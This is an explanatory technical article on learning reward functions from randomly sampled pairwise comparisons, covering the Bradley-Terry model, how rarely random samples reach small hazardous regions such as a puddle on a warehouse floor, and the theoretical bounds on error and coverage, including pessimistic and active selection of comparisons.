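# Random Sampling of Pairwise Comparisons in Continuous State Spaces: Sample Efficiency and Coverage

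## Learning a reward function from pairwise comparisons

Preference-based reward learning uses machine learning to infer what a person wants from their answers to questions of the form "which of these two is better?". A question and its answer together are called a *comparison*. One algorithm fits a function, called the *reward model*, to hundreds or thousands of comparisons so that it gives every possible item a score. A second algorithm then searches for behaviour that scores well.

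The method suits tasks in which people can recognise good behaviour but cannot write down a formula for it. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) trace the idea to two independent papers from 2011. The technique later became a standard way to tune language models.

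The simplest way to choose which pairs to show is to draw them at random. A continuous space contains infinitely many possible pairs. Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024) point out in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* that the pairs a person answers are a negligible fraction of these. Almost every score the reward model gives is therefore a generalisation from comparisons of other items.

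### States, segments and policies

Suppose a robot arm has to carry a full mug to a coaster on the other side of a table, and an open laptop is also on the table. A *state* is a complete description of the scene at one instant: the angles and speeds of the joints, the position and tilt of the mug, and the position of the laptop. These are all real numbers, so the state space is continuous. An *action* is the next motor command, and a *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state. Running the policy produces a *trajectory*, a sequence of states and actions from the start of an attempt to its end.

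People usually compare *segments*, short stretches of trajectory shown as video clips. Christiano and colleagues used clips of one to two seconds. They found that longer clips gave the reward model more information per clip but less per frame, and that raters shown very short clips spent most of their time working out what was happening. Some studies compare single states instead, and most of what follows holds for either.

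A reward function r(s, a) assigns a number to each state and action. The reward of a segment, R, is the sum of those numbers over its steps. The owner of the laptop wants the mug to arrive soon and full, but she cares far more that it never tips while it is above the keyboard. She can tell at a glance which of two clips is better, though she would struggle to say how many seconds of delay one degree of tilt is worth. The spill region is the set of states in which the mug is above the laptop and tilted far enough to spill.

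### The Bradley-Terry model and its loss

To learn from her answers, an algorithm needs an assumption about how answers depend on reward. Nearly everyone uses the one that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the chance that a person prefers segment A to segment B is the logistic function of the difference in reward:

P(A preferred to B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

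Chess ratings work the same way: a difference in Elo points between two players predicts how often one beats the other.

The true R is unknown, so the algorithm starts with a guess, usually a neural network with arbitrary weights, and adjusts it until the predicted probabilities match the answers. The measure of mismatch is the cross-entropy loss. For one comparison, with y = 1 if the person chose A, y = 0 if she chose B and y = 0.5 for a tie, it is

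loss = −( y · ln P(A preferred to B) + (1 − y) · ln P(B preferred to A) )

Suppose two clips of the arm, A and B, have three steps each. The current reward model gives the steps of A the rewards 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and the steps of B the rewards 0.4, 0.3 and −0.2. The totals are 1.5 and 0.5, the difference is 1, and the predicted chance that she prefers A is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. The loss is −ln 0.73 ≈ 0.31 if she chooses A and −ln 0.27 ≈ 1.31 if she chooses B.

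Training then adjusts the rewards to lower the loss. The slope of the loss with respect to R(A) − R(B) is P − y, which is −0.27 after the expected answer and +0.73 after the surprising one, so the slope is almost three times as steep after the surprising answer. The update raises the reward of the steps in the clip she chose and lowers the reward of the steps in the other. The calculation uses only the states in the two clips. The reward at any other state can change only because the network uses the same weights for many states.

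Practical versions add small corrections. Christiano and colleagues let raters mark two clips as incomparable and discarded those pairs. They also assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, because people make mistakes even when the right answer is obvious. With that correction, the 0.73 above becomes 0.71, and the prediction never exceeds 0.95, however large the difference in reward.

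The formula has hardly changed since, and *PrefMoE* (2026) gives the same probability and loss. It still makes a strong assumption about people. As *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) notes, it normally assumes that the answer depends only on which trajectory has the higher reward, and it doesn't model what the person was paying attention to. Errors from this assumption are a separate problem from having no comparisons, because they can spoil a reward model even when comparisons are plentiful.

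### Why comparisons constrain only differences

The formula depends only on the difference between R(A) and R(B). Adding 10 to the reward of every step in the mug example raises both totals by 30 and leaves the prediction at 0.73. Comparisons of three-step clips therefore cannot distinguish the original reward function from the shifted one. For this reason, Christiano and colleagues call the position of the rewards "underdetermined" and shift them to have zero mean.

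This relies on the two clips having the same length, as they usually do. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove that if people could compare clips of any length, including empty ones, infinitely many Bradley-Terry answers would also determine the reward's level. Their proof covers environments with finitely many states.

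Doubling every reward raises the probability of choosing A from 0.73 to 0.88, so how often people choose A carries information about the size of the difference in reward. Skalse and colleagues conclude that noisy answers of this kind reveal more than noiseless ones, which give only an order. Using this information requires knowing how noisy the person is, because a careful rater with mild preferences and a careless rater with strong ones can produce identical data. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, treat the scale of the rewards as arbitrary and reset it at regular intervals.

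Adding an arbitrary constant to the reward of every state does no harm, because it does not change which of two equally long behaviours scores higher. Adding one to only part of the state space can change this, and the comparisons may not rule it out. Suppose that the items are single states and that each state has its own independent reward. An *inside comparison*, with both items in the spill region, shows which of two spills is worse. Adding 50 to the reward of every state in the region changes no inside comparison and no comparison between two states outside it. Only a *mixed comparison*, with one item inside and one outside, shows how rewards in the region compare with rewards elsewhere. A thousand inside comparisons could therefore leave it open whether tipping the mug over the keyboard is better or worse than setting it down on the coaster. A neural network will still rank the two,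 since it does not treat states independently, but the ranking comes from its architecture and starting weights, because no one was asked to compare them.

In a linear reward model, R is a weight vector multiplied by a vector of features, such as the mug's tilt and its distance to the coaster. Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* course shows that the Bradley-Terry model is then ordinary logistic regression on the *feature difference*, the features of one item minus those of the other. If the mug has the same tilt in both clips, the tilt entry of the difference is zero, and the answer carries no information about the weight on tilt. Even a large data set can't be used to estimate that weight if the tilt matches within every pair.

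### The training loop

Most systems collect comparisons while the policy is still learning. The system stores the policy's behaviour in a *replay buffer*, shows a person pairs of segments from it, and refits the reward model to all the answers so far. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, which learns by trial and error from a numerical score, then adjusts the policy to get more of the learned reward, and the changed policy adds new behaviour to the buffer. In Christiano and colleagues' simulated robot tasks, 700 human answers, each taking three to five seconds, were enough to nearly match the performance of training on the true reward.

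The first comparisons in this loop show the behavior of an untrained policy, and what later comparisons show depends on what the policy has learned by then. When Christiano and colleagues instead collected every comparison at the start, the reward model captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but never learned to score any, which produced volleys that repeated endlessly.

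### Where random comparisons come from

*Random sampling* means drawing the items in each comparison from a fixed distribution, regardless of earlier answers. Ge and colleagues call this passive learning, a term from learning theory, in contrast to active learning, where earlier answers guide the choice of the next question. The definition does not specify the distribution. Three are common, and each undersamples a different part of the state space.

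One option is to draw states uniformly from a box, giving each coordinate a random value within its range. This is easy in a simulator, and each region is sampled in proportion to its volume. If the laptop covers 5% of the table and a tenth of the range of tilts would cause a spill, then one random placement of the mug in 200 falls in the spill region. That fraction, 0.005, is the *region probability*, p, which determines how many comparisons it takes to reach the region at all. In *Learning Perceptual Concepts by Bootstrapping from Human Queries*, Bobu, Paxton and colleagues (2021), who asked people to label single states rather than compare them, also had to deal with a low region probability. They were teaching a robot the meaning of "above", and two objects in random positions are rarely one above the other.

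Sampling from the box has another problem in high-dimensional state spaces. Christiano and colleagues say that random states there "will not be reachable", and that the desired behaviour occupies a thin surface within the space. Most draws would show unreachable states, such as a mug hanging in mid-air.

Most work therefore builds its questions directly from trajectories stored in the replay buffer, as Kaufmann and colleagues report. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for these methods, includes the simplest version, which picks pairs of segments uniformly from the buffer. This is far from sampling states uniformly, because a region now appears in proportion to how often the policy has visited it. The distribution stays fixed only until the policy changes. An untrained arm hardly ever lifts the mug, and Lee and colleagues observe that a random initial policy covers the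 state space poorly. A well-trained arm lifts the mug every time and takes the same clean route around the laptop. The spill region can therefore be rare in the samples both early and late in training, whatever its volume.

In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) drew pairs uniformly from an agent's own behaviour in a small two-room world that rewarded the agent for staying in one room. Because the agent stayed in that room, few comparisons involved the other, and the learned reward there was "largely unconstrained by the data". The original agent still did well. They then froze the reward model and trained new agents on it from scratch. Some beat the original agent, but nearly as many ended with close to no true reward. Reward models made of a single network had given spuriously high rewards to places the first agent seldom went, which could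 attract a new agent.

The same study also varied how long a simulated running robot trained between rounds of questions, while keeping the number of comparisons constant. With more training, the segments became concentrated in high-reward behaviour, and new agents trained on the resulting reward model did worse. The study offers this concentration as a hypothesis for the failure, but found no significant effect of this kind in its small discrete worlds. Still, the result is relevant to planning a data set, because a better policy produced a worse one.

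The third source is a fixed data set. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) defines the offline setting as one in which the learner gets a static collection of trajectories without rewards, plus comparisons between some of their segments, and cannot interact with the environment further. The trajectories come from whatever policy someone ran. For example, the experiments in *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) draw some of their pairs from the replay buffer of a partly trained policy. A region can be thinly represented in such a data set for the reasons already given, or missing entirely. If nobody put a laptop on the table during recording, p is exactly zero, and no number of additional comparisons from the same recordings will include a spill on a keyboard.

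Skalse and colleagues show that even infinitely many comparisons of complete trajectories leave the reward undetermined on transitions that the agent can never reach. This gap is harmless while the policy stays in that environment, because it will never collect those rewards. Gaps matter when someone applies the reward model to transitions that its comparisons did not cover, whether because the environment has changed, the agent is newly trained, or the same agent has found a new route. Skalse and colleagues note that if the reachable states differ greatly between the original and changed environments, the learned reward depends mostly on the learning algorithm's inductive bias, which is its tendency to prefer some functions to others that fit the data equally well.

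A reward model outputs a reward for a mug tilted above a keyboard even if no training comparison included a similar scene, and the output does not indicate whether one did. Testing on held-out comparisons from the same distribution does not reveal this gap, because they miss the same regions of the state space. Anyone planning or relying on a data set therefore needs to know how the learned reward behaves in those regions.

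## How many random comparisons it takes to reach a small region

A warehouse robot drives around a floor that measures 10 metres by 10. A round puddle 36 cm across, which can short out the robot's motors, covers about 0.1 square metres of the floor. Each item in a comparison is a single state, here the robot's position, and random sampling picks positions uniformly from the whole floor. The region probability, which is the chance that a sampled position is in the puddle, is therefore p = 0.1/100 = 0.001.

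### Mixed and inside comparisons

Each comparison draws two positions independently. Both are on dry floor with probability (1 − p)², or 0.998. The comparison is mixed with probability 2p(1 − p), or about one in 500, since either position may be the wet one. Both positions are in the puddle with probability p², or one in a million.

N comparisons use 2N positions, so the chance that none of these positions falls in the puddle is (1 − p)^(2N). For N = 1,000 and p = 0.001, this is 0.999^2000, or about 13.5%. Such a data set contains about two mixed comparisons on average.

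If a single comparison is of the wanted kind with probability q, then N comparisons include at least one with probability 1 − (1 − q)^N. A data set therefore needs about 3/q comparisons for a 95% chance of including one, because ln 20 is about 3. This is about 1.5/p comparisons for a mixed comparison and 3/p² for an inside one.

| Region probability p | Comparisons for a 95% chance of a mixed one | Comparisons for a 95% chance of an inside one |
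|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16 | 299 |
| 0.01 | 150 | 30,000 |
| 0.001 (the puddle) | 1,500 | 3 million |
| 0.000001 | 1.5 million | 3 trillion |

Christiano and colleagues' raters took three to five seconds per answer. At that pace, one person could reach the first mixed comparison in about two hours but would need 2,500 to 4,200 hours to reach the first inside comparison.

Puddle positions are more common in the data than the last column suggests. About six of the 6,000 positions in 3,000 comparisons will be in the puddle. Random pairing matches nearly all of them with positions on dry floor, so it takes an average of 1/p² comparisons, rather than 1/p, to get one with both positions in the puddle.

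All of this assumes that p is measured under the distribution the items are drawn from. For items from a replay buffer, p is the puddle's share of the buffer. If the robot has learned to steer around the puddle and only one stored position in 100,000 is wet, the first mixed comparison takes about 150,000 questions. Those few wet positions may also all come from one crossing, in which case further mixed comparisons would keep sampling the same strip of the puddle.

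### What each kind of comparison is good for

A robot that can drive around the puddle needs little more than mixed comparisons, which rank the puddle against the dry floor. Inside comparisons, which rank positions within the puddle, matter when the robot can't avoid it, for example when the only route to the loading dock runs through the water and the shallow edge is safer than the middle. Someone planning a data set should decide which of these rankings the robot needs, because the choice changes the number of comparisons required by a factor of 2,000.

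More data of the wrong kind does not help. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) illustrates this with an experiment in which people compared three-step segments from a delivery task on a grid, where every move carries a small penalty. In the first 1,437 comparisons, both segments always contained the same number of moves, so the penalty cancelled out of every pair. A reward model that adds up the rewards in a segment then led to behaviour far worse than moving at random. The researchers also collected pairs in which a segment ended early, and these revealed the penalty. With such pairs included, random fifths of the full data set, about 360 comparisons each, were enough for near-optimal behaviour. The penalty was unknown without these pairs for the same reason that the puddle's level is unknown without mixed comparisons.

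### The effect of dimension

Suppose the robot's state has six coordinates instead of two: two for its position on the floor, and one each for its heading, its speed, the weight of its load and the height at which it carries the load. The robot tips over only on one stretch of ramp, when it faces a certain way and drives fast with a heavy load held high. If this region covers a tenth of each coordinate's range, its probability is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. A 95% chance of at least one mixed comparison then takes 1.5 million questions.

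A region can therefore cover a large part of each coordinate's range and still have a tiny volume. In six dimensions, a region with the same probability as the puddle, 0.001, must span almost a third of every coordinate's range.

Extra coordinates matter only if the hazard depends on them. Driving into the puddle is bad at any speed and heading, so its probability stays at 0.001 however many coordinates the state has. Conditions that involve several coordinates become rare, which is why so few of Bobu and colleagues' random arrangements showed one object above another.

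So far the calculation has concerned one particular region. A planner who doesn't know where the hazards are may want to touch every part of the space. Cutting each of the six ranges into tenths gives a million equally likely cells, and the number of draws needed to hit them all is the coupon-collector problem from probability theory. When k of n cells are still empty, a draw lands in one of them with probability k/n, so the next new cell takes n/k draws on average. Adding these waits up gives

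expected draws = n(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) ≈ n(ln n + 0.577)

For a million cells, this is 14.4 million draws, or 7.2 million comparisons. More than half of the draws go to finding the last 1,000 cells. A data set of 1,000 comparisons can reach at most 2,000 cells, or 0.2% of the total.

Sampling every cell at least once is not enough to rank them. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020) note in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* that one comparison supplies at most one bit of information. Ranking 1,000 puddle-sized cells of the warehouse floor by reward takes log₂(1000!) ≈ 8,500 bits, and so at least 8,500 comparisons. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) cite a similar lower bound for random pairs in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. Estimating n separate scores takes at least on the order of n log n comparisons, and the best known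 methods need on the order of n log³ n. A public chatbot leaderboard with 1.7 million comparisons for 130 systems easily meets this requirement. Data sets for reward models usually fall far short of it, because each item typically appears in just one comparison.

### How much one answer reveals

Mixed comparisons also differ in how much information they provide. Let s be the probability that the person prefers the first item. Under the Bradley-Terry model, one answer provides s(1 − s) of Fisher information about the difference in reward. The variance of an unbiased estimate cannot be smaller than one divided by the total Fisher information in the answers. Stanford's course shows that the information peaks at s = 0.5, when the person is equally likely to choose either item.

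| Difference in reward | Chance of preferring the better item | Information, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.73 | 79% |
| 2 | 0.88 | 42% |
| 4 | 0.98 | 7% |
| 6 | 0.998 | 1% |

Suppose that every wet position is 6 units worse than every dry one. The person then picks the dry floor in 399 of every 400 mixed comparisons. Five choices of the dry floor in a row are decent evidence that the puddle is worse, since they would happen only once in 32 tries if the two were equally good. Random sampling needs about 4,600 comparisons for a 95% chance of including at least five mixed ones.

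Those five answers give very little information about how much worse the puddle is, because a gap of 3 would produce them 78% of the time and a gap of 300 practically every time. Yet the best action for the robot can depend on the size of the gap. If a shortcut gains 0.5 units of reward but has a 1% risk of skidding into the puddle, the robot should take it when the gap is 6 but not when the gap is 300.

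Estimating a gap near zero with a standard error of 0.5 takes 16 answers, while estimating a gap of 6 equally precisely takes about 1,600. If one random comparison in 500 is mixed, collecting those 1,600 answers takes roughly 800,000 random comparisons. If a tenth of all answers are random, as Christiano and colleagues assume, the information at a gap of 6 falls by another factor of 25, because an occasional answer favoring the puddle is then far more likely to be an error than evidence of a smaller gap.

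The flattening of the logistic curve also affects theoretical results. Sun and colleagues show that dividing an error in the predicted preference probability s by s(1 − s) gives the error in reward, and conclude that the two items should be fairly close in reward. At a gap of 6, misjudging the probability by 0.001 shifts the estimated gap by about 0.4. According to *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025), uncertainty about reward in the worst case exceeds uncertainty about preference by a factor that grows exponentially with the largest reward.

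Obvious comparisons have the advantage of being easier to answer correctly. Sun and colleagues analyze a case where rewards follow a bell curve and raters make fewer mistakes when the gap between two rewards is larger. Raising the variance of the rewards tenfold increases the share of correct answers from 67% to 84%. Easy comparisons therefore work well if the robot only needs to learn the right order.

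For a linear reward model, the information in an answer also depends on the feature difference between the two items. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, write this information as the feature difference multiplied by its own transpose and by s(1 − s). The most informative comparisons are therefore between items that differ a lot in their features but are about equally good. Shen, Sun and Ton liken a comparison with an obvious answer to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player's strength.

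Comparing the puddle with dry floor through intermediate states would take fewer answers. If scraping a shelf is 2 units worse than dry floor and dropping a box is 4 units worse, each of the three steps from dry floor to the puddle is 2 units. About 340 answers across the three steps give the same precision as 1,600 direct comparisons of the puddle with dry floor. Random sampling would seldom produce these pairs, because all three hazards are rare and two of the three steps compare one rare state with another.

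### The effect of segment length

When people compare single positions, both positions are dry in 998 of every 1,000 comparisons. If all dry floor is equally good, the correct answer in those cases is a tie, which teaches the model that dry floor is uniform but nothing about the puddle. *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025), which also compares single states, lets people answer that two states are equivalent.

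Clips reach the puddle more often. Suppose each clip shows the robot driving in a straight line for two seconds at half a metre per second, so it covers one metre. The clip touches the puddle if it starts in the water or in a strip one metre long and 36 cm wide leading up to it. Those starting points cover about 0.46 square metres, so the chance is 0.0046. The number of comparisons needed for a 95% chance of a mixed one, where one clip touches the puddle and the other doesn't, falls from 1,500 to about 330. For a comparison in which both clips touch the puddle, it falls from 3 million to about 144,000.

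The share of wet steps stays at one in 1,000 when clips are longer. At 25 steps per second, a clip that touches the puddle has on average 11 wet steps out of 50. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the summed reward over the clip, so when the person rejects it, training lowers the reward of each of the 39 dry steps as much as that of each wet one. Other comparisons will restore the reward of floor far from the puddle, but the floor right next to it keeps appearing in rejected clips. The model may therefore learn a hazard with a blurred edge, up to a metre wider than the real one.

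*PAWS* (2026) offers some evidence of this blurring. It measured how well two kinds of policy update preserved an expert's ranking of behaviours after training on 500 comparisons of 64-step segments. The rank correlation with the expert was 0.22 for updates based on whole segments and 0.05 for updates based on single steps, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Both correlations are low, but the one for single steps is close to zero.

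Whether longer segments are more efficient depends on which resource is limited. *SP3O* (2026) treats the number of steps a person watches as fixed, so N steps yield N/(2L) comparisons of segments of length L. In the warehouse, single positions yield about 11 times as many mixed comparisons per step watched as two-second clips. However, the paper places the best length somewhere between the two, because people judge single steps poorly without seeing what follows.

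If human time is the limit, short clips look better than single states. Christiano and colleagues found that people compare short clips nearly as fast as single states, and that single states would have required significantly more comparisons to get the same results on their robot tasks. If the number of comparisons is the limit, even longer segments may be best. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* tested segments of 1 to 20 steps on 30 small simulated grid tasks, with 3 to 3,000 synthetic comparisons. For the model that sums rewards, longer segments gave clearly better results when the answers were noiseless and somewhat better results when they were noisy. Working out which states in a segment explained a preference was evidently not a serious problem on those grids, where the reward depended on a handful of features that recurred all over the map.

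### When other comparisons can stand in

The counts above describe the worst case, in which the reward of one state says nothing about the reward of any other. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, work out what this implies for a policy. In their model each item has an independent, normally distributed reward with standard deviation σ, and only a random fraction p of the items is relevant to the task at hand. M comparisons involve at most 2M items, of which about 2pM are relevant. Every other item keeps the average reward as its estimate. However the policy uses the data, its expected gain over a blind choice is at most

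σ √(2 ln(1 + 2pM))

With p = 0.001, 1,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 1.5σ, and 10,000 allow at most 2.5σ. The study also included language-model reward models trained on up to 300,000 comparisons, and their results closely fitted the predicted slow growth with M. Those models generalise between items, so the diminishing returns don't seem to be confined to the worst case. The experiments did not test the role of p, which Aouad and colleagues describe as a stylised measure of how well the data carry over from one prompt to another.

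To do better, a reward model has to assume that similar states have similar rewards. Bıyık and colleagues make this assumption explicit with a Gaussian process, a statistical model in which the correlation between two rewards falls with the distance between their features. If the correlation on the warehouse floor is exp(−d²), with d in metres, then positions half a metre apart have a correlation of 0.78 and positions two metres apart have a correlation of 0.02. Any comparison that includes a position within a metre of the puddle's edge would then give some information about the puddle, and about 35 random comparisons would be enough for a 95% chance of getting at least one. How fast the error shrinks for smooth rewards depends heavily on dimension.

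Assuming a smooth reward can make up for missing comparisons only when the reward changes over distances larger than the region, and a puddle has a sharp edge. Under this model, the reward on dry floor 20 cm from the water has a correlation of 0.87 with the reward at the puddle's centre. Random sampling finds far more of that dry floor than of the puddle, so favourable comparisons there would also raise the estimate for the water. The model would then predict with fairly high confidence that the puddle is safe, which is worse than having no estimate.

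With a well-chosen feature, comparisons elsewhere can inform a model about a small region even when the reward changes more sharply there. Suppose a linear reward model includes the depth of water under the wheels as a feature. If 5% of the floor is damp, about 30 random comparisons give a 95% chance that at least one pairs damp floor with dry floor. The answer to that comparison helps estimate the weight on depth, which also applies to the puddle. Features matter in the same way in Bıyık and colleagues' mini-golf task, where a robot hits a ball towards eight targets of different value. A linear model would need features such as the distance to every target, while their Gaussian process used only the speed and angle of the shot.

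The feature has to capture what makes the region bad, and its relationship to the penalty has to be the same there as elsewhere. A millimetre of water makes the wheels slip a little, but a puddle two centimetres deep destroys the motors. A weight learned from damp floor would predict a penalty only 20 times as large for the puddle, and more comparisons on damp floor would not correct that prediction.

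## What has been proved about learning from randomly drawn comparisons

A linear reward model with six features has only six weights to learn, so it does not need a comparison from every cell of the warehouse floor. Theorems about reward learning quantify this by assuming a form for the reward and a rule for drawing the comparisons, then bounding the error that remains after n answers. Most of them average the error over the distribution the comparisons were drawn from. A rarely sampled region, such as the puddle, contributes little to this average, so its error can be large even when the bound is small.

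### Errors in directions the data hardly contain

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) studies linear rewards with d known features and unknown weights. The pairs come from a fixed distribution, and people answer according to the Bradley-Terry model. The algorithm picks the weights that make the observed answers most probable, which is the same as minimising the cross-entropy loss.

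Their bound uses a matrix Σ that describes the feature differences in the data. If zᵢ is the feature difference in comparison i, then Σ is the average of zᵢzᵢᵀ over all n comparisons. Let e be the learned weights minus the true weights. With probability at least 1 − δ,

√(eᵀΣe) ≤ C √((d + ln(1/δ)) / (γ²n))

C is an unspecified constant, and γ depends on the range of the rewards. The full statement adds a small regularisation term for data sets that miss a direction altogether.

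The quantity eᵀΣe is the average of (e·zᵢ)², where e·zᵢ is the error in the predicted reward difference for comparison i. The theorem therefore bounds the root-mean-square of these errors over the data set, but not the error in each weight separately.

Suppose that one feature is 1 in the puddle and 0 on dry floor. Its entry in the feature difference is zero except in mixed comparisons, which make up one comparison in 500. If the weight on this feature is wrong by 2.2 and every other weight is right, the predictions are off by 2.2 in mixed comparisons and exact in the rest, so the root-mean-square error is only 0.1. A fit with a small average error can therefore misjudge the puddle's penalty by 22 times that average. Since errors shrink with the square root of n, learning this weight as precisely as one whose feature difference has a mean square of 1 takes 500 times as many comparisons. If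 the data contain no mixed comparisons, the puddle's entry in Σ is zero, and the only limit on its weight is the one that Zhu and colleagues assume.

The factor γ is s(1 − s) from the previous section, evaluated at the largest reward the assumptions allow. If that reward is 6, γ is about 1/405, compared with 1/4 for rewards near zero. Because the bound contains γ², the number of comparisons it requires grows by a factor of about 10,000. This is a worst-case figure, calculated as if every comparison's answer were as predictable as that of the most one-sided comparison.

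### Pessimism as a reply to poor coverage

We learn the weights to choose good behaviour. The *suboptimality gap* is the reward lost by acting on the learned reward instead of the true one. Zhu and colleagues prove that the greedy policy, which takes the action with the highest learned reward, can fail badly. There is a problem with four actions, and a way of sampling comparisons, for which this policy's expected gap is at least 0.1 for every n above 1.

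A single misleading answer can cause this kind of failure. Suppose that a route through the puddle has its own weight, is 1 unit worse than the dry route, and appears in only one comparison. The person prefers the wet route with probability 0.27. If she does, the most probable weights make its reward as high as the assumed limit allows, because no other answer contradicts hers, and the robot drives through the water. The expected loss over both possible answers is 0.27 units, and no number of further comparisons between dry positions would reduce it.

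The loss persists only because the crucial comparison stays rare as the data set grows. If the distribution is fixed and every feature direction appears in it with some frequency, the bound on the weights shrinks as 1/√n and the greedy policy's gap goes to zero. The theorem therefore shows the risk of data sets that grow without becoming more varied, such as a replay buffer filled by a robot that always takes the same route.

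Zhu and colleagues' remedy is to choose pessimistically. The algorithm first finds all the weight vectors that satisfy the error bound around its estimate. They form an ellipsoid, which is long in the directions that the comparisons hardly contain. It then gives each policy the lowest value that any of these weight vectors would assign to it, and picks the policy with the highest such value. For a linear reward, this lowest value equals

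estimated value − f · ‖Σ^(−1/2)(average features of the policy − v)‖

where f is the error bound and v is a reference vector. The second term is a penalty for behaviour whose features the comparisons cover poorly. The wet route with one favourable answer has a high estimate but also a high penalty, and the penalty does not shrink as n grows, since only one comparison supports the estimate. The robot stays on the dry route. In the four-action problem, the gap of the pessimistic policy falls as 1/√n.

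The reference vector v is included because comparisons reveal only differences. Zhu and colleagues give the example of two actions with features (1, 1) and (1, 0). The difference is (0, 1), so the data contain no information about the first feature, and a penalty based on the raw features could be arbitrarily large. But the first feature is the same for both actions, so it cannot affect the choice, and subtracting v = (1, 0) removes it. As a rule of thumb, they suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as v.

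The pessimistic policy's gap is at most f times a coverage coefficient, which is the norm in the formula above evaluated for the best policy. The data therefore need to cover only the best policy, or another policy with acceptable performance. Missing comparisons in the puddle don't matter if there is a dry route to the loading dock and the data contain plenty of dry floor, but they weaken the guarantee if every route runs through the water. A feature that differs in only one comparison in 500 contributes a coefficient of about 22.

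No other method can improve much on this. Zhu and colleagues prove that for a coverage coefficient of Λ, every algorithm has a gap of at least a constant times Λ√(d/n) on some problem. Doubling the coefficient therefore requires four times as much data to keep this bound the same. Pessimism keeps the robot away from places that the comparisons do not cover, but the robot still doesn't learn how to behave there. A pessimistic robot will also ignore a harmless shortcut if too few comparisons include it.

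The guarantee is an average over starting states drawn from the same distribution as those in the data, so it does not apply to a different warehouse. It also assumes that the features are complete. If nobody included a feature for water, the omission cannot be detected from Σ. Zhu and colleagues say that their algorithm may not be directly implementable for neural networks, and they point to approximations, such as the penalty that language model developers commonly use to keep the tuned model close to the original.

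### Predicting answers and recovering weights

Ge and colleagues separate two goals that the covariance bound does not distinguish: predicting which item is better in new pairs from the same distribution, and estimating the weights themselves. They assume m features with values between 0 and 1, and nonnegative weights that add up to 1.

If people never make mistakes, prediction is easy. The number of random comparisons needed to be wrong on at most a fraction ε of new pairs, with probability 1 − δ, is of the order of

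(m + ln(1/δ)) / ε

This holds for every distribution of pairs. Each answer shows which side of a plane through the origin the feature difference lies on, and the weight vector is perpendicular to that plane. Learning such a plane from labelled points is a classical problem with a known solution.

The result needs no assumption about coverage because pairs that are rare in the data are equally rare in the test. A reward model that gets every mixed comparison in the warehouse wrong still has an error rate of 0.002. Guaranteeing that a model ranks at least half of them correctly requires ε = 0.001. With six features and δ = 0.05, the expression then comes to about 9,000 comparisons, not counting its unspecified constant factor.

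Recovering the weights can be impossible. Suppose every comparison is between a fast, dry route and a slow, wet one. A person who cares only about speed and one who cares only about keeping the motors dry will always give the same answers. Their weight vectors, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are √2 apart, so any estimate is at least 0.7 away from one of them. Ge and colleagues use a distribution of this kind to prove that, without noise, no algorithm can recover the weights reliably from any finite number of comparisons. Yet predicting further answers from this distribution requires no data, because the fast, dry route is always preferred.

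The result shows only that the weights cannot be learned from some distributions. A data set with real trade-offs, such as fast and wet against slow and dry, does constrain the weights. It fails only if the trade-offs are too few or too similar. One can therefore check a data set for this problem by looking for pairs in which neither item is better on every feature.

Noise can help here. Suppose that one route is faster by 0.8 and drier by 0.2. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a person who cares only about speed prefers it 69% of the time, while one who cares only about dryness prefers it 55% of the time. Enough answers to such questions would tell the two people apart. Ge and colleagues show that the covariance bound holds for a wider class of noise models than Bradley-Terry. If the mean squared feature difference is at least c in every direction, the error in the weights is at most a constant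 times

√((m + ln(1/δ)) / (c·n))

Random comparisons can therefore recover the weights if they cover every direction and the noise model is right. The condition on the noise model is hard to meet because the frequencies of 69% and 55% also depend on how noisy the person's answers are. Ge and colleagues fix the noise level by requiring the weights to add up to 1 and using the standard logistic curve.

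Noise makes prediction harder in the worst case. If the odds of either answer approach 50/50 as the two rewards approach each other, as they do in the Bradley-Terry model, the number of comparisons needed grows exponentially in 1/ε for some distributions. The proof uses a distribution that presents the same almost tied pair every time. This has little bearing on practice, since choosing the wrong item from an almost tied pair loses almost no reward. Ge and colleagues also show that a polynomial number of comparisons is enough when the distribution is "well-behaved", which roughly means that it has some density near the origin in every direction, no sharp peaks and few extreme values. This result therefore assumes coverage, since such a distribution cannot leave out a feature direction.

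### What choosing the questions adds

An active learner chooses its own pairs, so it avoids the distributions that make learning from random pairs hopeless. Ge and colleagues give an algorithm that works like a binary search. It tracks the set of weights that agree with all the answers so far. At each step, it constructs a pair whose feature difference splits this set roughly in half along one dimension, and the answer rules out one of the halves. With noise-free answers, the algorithm needs on the order of m ln(√m/ε) questions to reach an error of ε.

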